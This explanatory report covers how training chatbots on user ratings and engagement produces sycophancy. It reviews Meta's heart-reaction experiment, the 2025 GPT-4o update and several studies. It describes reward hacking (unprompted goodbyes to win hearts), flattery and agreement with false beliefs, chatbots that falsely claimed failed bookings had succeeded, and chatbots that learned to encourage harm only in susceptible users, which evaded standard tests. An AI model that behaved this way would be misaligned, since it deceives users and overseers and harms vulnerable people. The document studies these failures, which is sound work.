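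| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The smaller increase is only just statistically significant. Neither figure measures what users thought of the other 99.9% of messages. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, not from users, but they suggest that the assistant became less useful as it became more popular with the people who gave hearts.

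The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model increases its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations unprompted, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

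Training on hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to refusals, even justified ones. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Different engagement signals from the same users can teach a chatbot opposite habits. Rewarding long conversations, for example, would probably not have produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

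Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. They gave 10,000 fixed prompts to each of ten earlier versions, none trained directly on hearts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. A company could therefore reject a version before any user tried it, because a model of past users' reactions predicted fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using these predictions only alongside other checks, since on their own they would mostly select for a positive tone.

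The correlation might also weaken once developers train a chatbot to score well on the same reward model. Something similar happened with version 12 of Meta's characters. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since treated win rates above 65% as a warning that training has fitted the chatbot to the reward model more than to what users like.

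### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, they made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised users when it should have corrected or doubted them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

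OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding another signal can have this effect even if the weight on the primary signal stays the same. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness fell from 70% to 54% of the total weight when the weight on hearts rose from 0 to 0.3. OpenAI did not give the corresponding figures for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell how much the primary signal's share changed.

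The company called this explanation an early assessment. It thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), similarly reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the shift on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The ratings are therefore the main suspected cause, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this directly.

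#### Why the checks did not stop it

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B tests liked the new model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning version, known internally as HH, made users more likely to come back daily.

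Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

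The A/B test was a poor check on the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because both measured whether users liked the answers. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, they may also prefer the flattering version in a test. The expert testers were a more independent check because they were judging whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles.

#### Release and rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

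It is unclear why the public reaction differed so much from the A/B test. Users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the people who complained were self-selected and may have been a minority who disliked what most users enjoyed.

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because returning to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the signal added in April cannot explain all of the sycophancy. Training on side-by-side choices may have contributed. According to the Wall Street Journal article, this training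 was a major reason for GPT-4o's popularity, but early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch. It said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not promise to stop using ratings.

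OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The company says it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026). An independent study involving City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. By October 2026, people alleging harm from GPT-4o had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI.

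OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, 2026). In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

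OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it. By then, OpenAI had drawn on what those users liked about GPT-4o, including its warmth and conversational style, to design its newer models. It had also added settings that let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is without changing the default for everyone else.

### How developers describe their use of ratings in 2026

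In a paper led by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in chatbot training, although developers often add synthetic data generated from written principles. They note that most of the human choices used in this training capture short-term preferences.

Meta's main reward model for its AI characters learns from trained annotators, whose choices the company can check for quality. Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. As a compromise, predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes, only help to rank several answers that existing models have written. Meta then trains the new model to imitate the best of them. User behaviour can therefore favour only answers that some model already gives, which leaves less room for reward hacking.

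Relying less on thumbs ratings made the training signal cleaner, but Meta was still trying to increase engagement. Part of the annotators' task was to choose the more engaging of two answers, and Meta still judged each new version by how much people used it.

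## Whether user ratings reward agreement

A chatbot should agree with users who are right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In one of its examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A chatbot should sympathise and can support an honest review that warns other tenants, but approving the fake accounts would be sycophantic. A single answer can therefore contain both appropriate and inappropriate agreement.

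Measuring whether user ratings reward agreement requires judging the user's claim as well as the chatbot's answer. In work done at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model for both. It sorted claims into seven classes, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, and rated answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments matched those of human judges on about 92% of 299 answers and 93% of a further 99.

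### The origin of the claim

Some AI researchers suspected in 2021 that training on human judgements would teach models to please the judges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether such judgements encourage this behaviour, called sycophancy. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. For instance, when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so that feedback was an obvious possible cause.

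The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

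"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested 266 common misconceptions on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's message and could not look anything up, so their mistakes may come more from failing to recognise a falsehood than from wanting to be agreed with.

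During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy, which is a more cautious claim than the common summary that human feedback makes chatbots flatter people.

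### Whose choices favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to HH-RLHF and added two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote between answers that usually come from two different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

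The researchers graded 41,783 examples in which the user had made a claim, and checked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable or less agreeable than the rejected one. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
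| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Many pairs of answers were equally agreeable, which keeps the margins small. Among the pairs that differed, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Whether that tilt rewards sycophancy depends on the claims. The next table gives the margins, in points, for some combinations of validity and subject.

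| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer by a large margin where the user was right and by a small margin on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well, because its largest margin, 23.4 points, was on invalid moral claims, where agreement is least warranted. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred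 the less agreeable answer to such claims. These figures may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any combination with more than 100 examples.

The contrast suggests that the results depend on who rates the answers and what they think they are rating. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer is more pleasant to read, while a Community Alignment annotator may treat the choice as a question about values. But the datasets also contain different requests and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters. The effect of stakes also varied between datasets. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

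Thumbs ratings in a chatbot probably resemble Chatbot Arena votes most closely, because in both cases ordinary users judge answers for themselves. Even a dataset that rewards agreement only when the user is right carries some risk. If most users in it are right, a model may learn to agree with users in general, including those who are wrong.

### How a small tilt can grow in training

The margins in these datasets look too small to produce a chatbot that flatters people constantly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can enlarge them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described earlier. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

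average reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting ones. β is the strength of the penalty, a different quantity from the β in KTO. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two answers,

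new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β)

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct it, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The trained model then agrees 88% of the time.

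| Penalty strength β | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates the split, because training pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer even when its lead is small. This effect can also reduce sycophancy. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, training with a β of 0.1 would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%.

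The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it did so only 5% of the time, the same training would raise this to 28%. If a model almost always states the facts, whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify.

#### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training finds the best possible solution. It also has only two answers, which differ in nothing else the reward measures. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, training stops before reaching the best solution, and companies combine several reward signals. The 88% therefore illustrates how strong the effect can be and is not a forecast for any product.

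When there are many possible answers, the side that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average reward. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 60 to 40, but they prefer the tenth correction, which is unusually convincing, by 99 to 1. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons, yet the corrections have the higher average reward because the tenth scores so well. Training would then favour correcting the user. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

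#### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions, where training on the scores would have taught a chatbot to repeat the user's error. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

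The researchers suspect that the tilt toward agreement is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who holds a misconception may believe an answer that repeats it, and so prefer that answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person having the conversation, so if the researchers are right, these ratings should reward agreement more than independent raters do. The large margin in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but nobody has tested it directly.

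Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops this growth, a penalty subtracted from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would return the model to an even split. But the developers would need a detector that reliably recognises both false claims and veiled agreement, and training might exploit any mistakes it made.

### Agreement from other sources

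Ratings may explain less of the sycophancy in finished chatbots than this mechanism suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with a user's stated opinions, and flattered users who asked for personal advice.

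The models were already sycophantic after training on example answers, before any preference training. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The examples had a much larger effect on personal advice, where scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%.

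These results are compatible with the theory, in which preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy. But they are evidence against ratings being the main cause, at least in these fairly small models. Ratings may still have had an indirect influence, because many of the example answers were written by other AI models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because the developers of those models have not published enough detail about their training.

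#### Automated judges

Developers can also have a language model rate the answers using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such criteria can reward agreement by accident. They chose 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

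The researchers trained a small Llama model to meet each set of criteria, and another to meet criteria that prioritized the opposite of the value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the model trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on its opposite. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to almost 3 at the end.

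The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that replacing human raters with a language model does not guarantee less sycophancy, but not how often automated judges cause sycophancy in practice.

#### What the chatbot knows about the user

A chatbot can become more sycophantic without further training. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and add it to the model's input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary sender. Putting the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

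The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message, not just to extra text. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no added context. Even without a profile, long conversations that revealed something about a user, including a different user, raised the rate by about 2 points, whereas a long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

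Real profiles are sparser and less consistent than these invented ones, so the effect in products is probably smaller. Its direction matches OpenAI's observation, after the GPT-4o update, that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The effect also makes ratings harder to use, because a thumbs-up may reflect the profile's influence as much as anything the model learned in training.

### What Claude users approved of

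The datasets above record choices between answers, mostly by people with nothing at stake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a later team with the same lead author as the 2023 study, examined thumbs ratings from people using Claude for their own purposes. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort users in one of three ways:

- Their beliefs could become less accurate, for instance if Claude confirmed that colleagues and relatives were conspiring against them.
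- Their value judgements could stop being their own, for instance if they let Claude decide whether a partner was "toxic" and whether to leave.
- Their actions could stop reflecting their values, for instance if they sent a partner messages that Claude had scripted word for word.

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, at 0.076%, though it was the most common of the three kinds measured at that level. It usually came from flattering validation and much less often from outright fabrication. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

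The researchers used the user feedback mentioned earlier, which covers more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it did not arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

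#### When users had acted on the advice

A few conversations also showed signs that the distortion had happened. Some users wrote that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, and then cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up than average. Most of these users still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to rate it poorly.

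Users gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given before such a message is sent cannot reflect how the recipient responds.

But the low ratings follow partly from how the researchers identified these cases. Regret was one of the main signs they looked for, and people who express regret tend to give a thumbs-down. A user who sent a scripted message and was pleased with the result, or regretted it only a month later, would usually leave no sign. The comparison therefore shows that regret lowers ratings when users return to express it, but not how often following the advice leads to regret.

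#### Limits of the thumbs data

The usual weaknesses of thumbs ratings apply here too, and the researchers compared ratings of whole conversations instead of individual answers. Users may have liked a conversation for other reasons, such as a well-written draft, and might have liked a more careful reply just as much. Anthropic's data cover only Claude. The language model that classified the conversations made mistakes, though it was usually within one severity level of human judges.

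The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, leaned towards problematic answers as the thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, such as a request for a moral verdict on someone, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not change the share of problematic ones much. The model therefore did not show the strong leaning that the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem either, although better answers were often available.

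### Flattering advice and the people who prefer it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested experimentally whether flattery itself earns approval and how it affects people, neither of which observational data can show. They first found that, on general requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do far more often than human respondents did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

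The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether this was acceptable. In the top-voted reply, a person explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person who asked for intending to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared answers that endorsed a person's behaviour with answers that disapproved of it. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how endorsing answers changed people's ratings, relative to disapproving ones.

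| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

The effects were smaller but still present in the live chat, where people knew the other person and remembered what had happened. On the seven-point scale, participants who had chatted with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. Participants who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person, compared with 50% among those who had received endorsing ones.

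Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to consult it again in the live chat and one of the other experiments. A company that trained on quality ratings, or chose between versions by how many people came back, would therefore tend to favour the model that left people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken a flattering model's effect on participants' judgements. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI model rather than a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and the effects were larger among participants who saw their adviser as more objective.

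The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore do not show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the endorsement may have been warranted. The study also measured what people intended to do after one conversation and did not track whether they apologised or kept using the chatbot.

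A preference for flattering advice may also differ from the social media habits that people try to restrain. Participants who set time limits on their apps knew that they used them more than they wanted to. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion lack information more than self-control, so they have no reason to set a limit. Cheng and colleagues did not ask their participants whether they would still prefer the flattering answer if they knew how it had changed their view of the dispute.

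## Training for the approval of vulnerable users and for longer use

A chatbot can earn high ratings from most users by giving good advice and from a few by encouraging them to do something harmful. Suppose 2% of users depend on a chatbot and want to hear that their plans are fine, however reckless. They rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

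| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If the chatbot could not tell dependent users from others, encouraging everyone would score higher than honest advice only if dependent users made up more than 60% of the total. If it can tell them apart, it scores best by encouraging the 2% who are dependent and advising the rest honestly. This raises the average score by only 0.08, and most users see no difference. Someone who checks 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding none with a dependent user.

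Although developers usually train one chatbot for everybody, it can tell users apart by their stored profiles or by what they write.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings levelled off.

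The chatbot learned different habits in the four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. The chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences and began to encourage them. It told a pharmacist who was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets that her plan was clever.
- In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
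- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The simulation assumed that they would then have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly.
- In the politics setting, the original model already tended to agree with users. Training strengthened this until it agreed with even the most extreme views.

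These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely behaved badly outside the politics and advice settings. Training also produced harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

#### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

At first, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth. They therefore divided the users into two groups. Users whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose profiles suggested independence rewarded sound advice.

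Even when susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising nearly everyone else appropriately. It could also learn to target susceptible users without a profile that described them as gullible. In further tests with equal numbers of both groups, some profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this difference. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers did not report whether such indirect cues are enough when only 2% of users are susceptible.

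Williams and colleagues also had a version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this does not establish that the chatbot intended to deceive. But a developer who read the reasoning could find a plausible defence of the harm instead of a warning.

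#### Safety training and standard tests

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking setting, however, filtering led the chatbot to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead try to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

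Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model, probably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful answers. Adding safety examples to the training improved a chatbot's scores on these tests without removing the harmful behaviour.

### Whether real users would teach the same lesson

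Williams and colleagues had instructed some simulated users to reward harmful answers, so it is not surprising that the chatbots learned to give them. This leaves open whether enough real people would do the same. The researchers concede that their simulation does not represent users in general and that parts of it are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but they argue that their result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. People may do so because they enjoy validation, rate an answer before its consequences appear, or do not know what the chatbot did behind the scenes. Training chatbots this way on real people would be expensive and might be unethical.

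This reply supports the claim that training can produce targeting, but it does not show how likely targeting is in a product. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas real users rate very few. Companies also combine ratings with other reward signals, which may penalise harmful answers.

Two findings about real users make such a minority more plausible. In Anthropic's data on real Claude conversations, users gave above-average ratings where they had visibly adopted false beliefs. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming answers. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but this is not the share of chatbot users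 who are addicted. They also argue that affirmation can help people in distress, so a high rating from a vulnerable user doesn't necessarily mean the answer was harmful.

Neither study trained a chatbot on these reactions. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used real people, but its main results were averages over all of them, which could hide targeting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measured how often models used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed, but not whether the models had learned those tactics from user ratings. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2% experiment with real ratings and a current model.

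#### Simulated users as part of the product

Developers also train with simulated users, so an experiment that relies on them can still resemble practice. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from a short-video platform to predict whether a particular person would like, share, dislike or comment on an item. They then used this model's simulated ratings as the reward signal for training a smaller recommender. This method lets a developer compare several recommendations for a user without showing that user any of them. The researchers tested the recommender on public review data, not on a live service.

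The simulator uses each user's history to predict how that user will react, and targeting requires the same ability. If the logs show that some people react well to harmful items, an accurate simulator will reproduce that pattern, and a recommender trained on it can learn to recommend those items to them. An inaccurate simulator could reward items that nobody wants. *Rushes* (2026), a study of choices that Xbox volunteers made in an interactive story, found that leading language models predicted these choices less well than a simple model based on each person's past choices. A language model told to play a user, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to what any particular person would reward.

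### Training for longer conversations and return visits

Developers can also train a chatbot to keep people talking or bring them back, without asking for ratings. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe doing this on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They left the chatbot unchanged and had it write four possible replies to each message. A reward model trained on past conversations then chose which one to send.

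The researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
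|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most, but choosing replies that people accepted increased retention about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the last two rows is uncertain. In a separate test, choosing the replies most likely to get the top star rating had no clear effect on conversation length.

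Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and return more often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), an analysis of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found that the two can conflict. The tenth of users with the longest conversations started fewer conversations than average. This is only a correlation, and some people may have satisfied their curiosity in one long session. But the potato-chip model would also predict this pattern if the conversations were hard to stop and not worth repeating.

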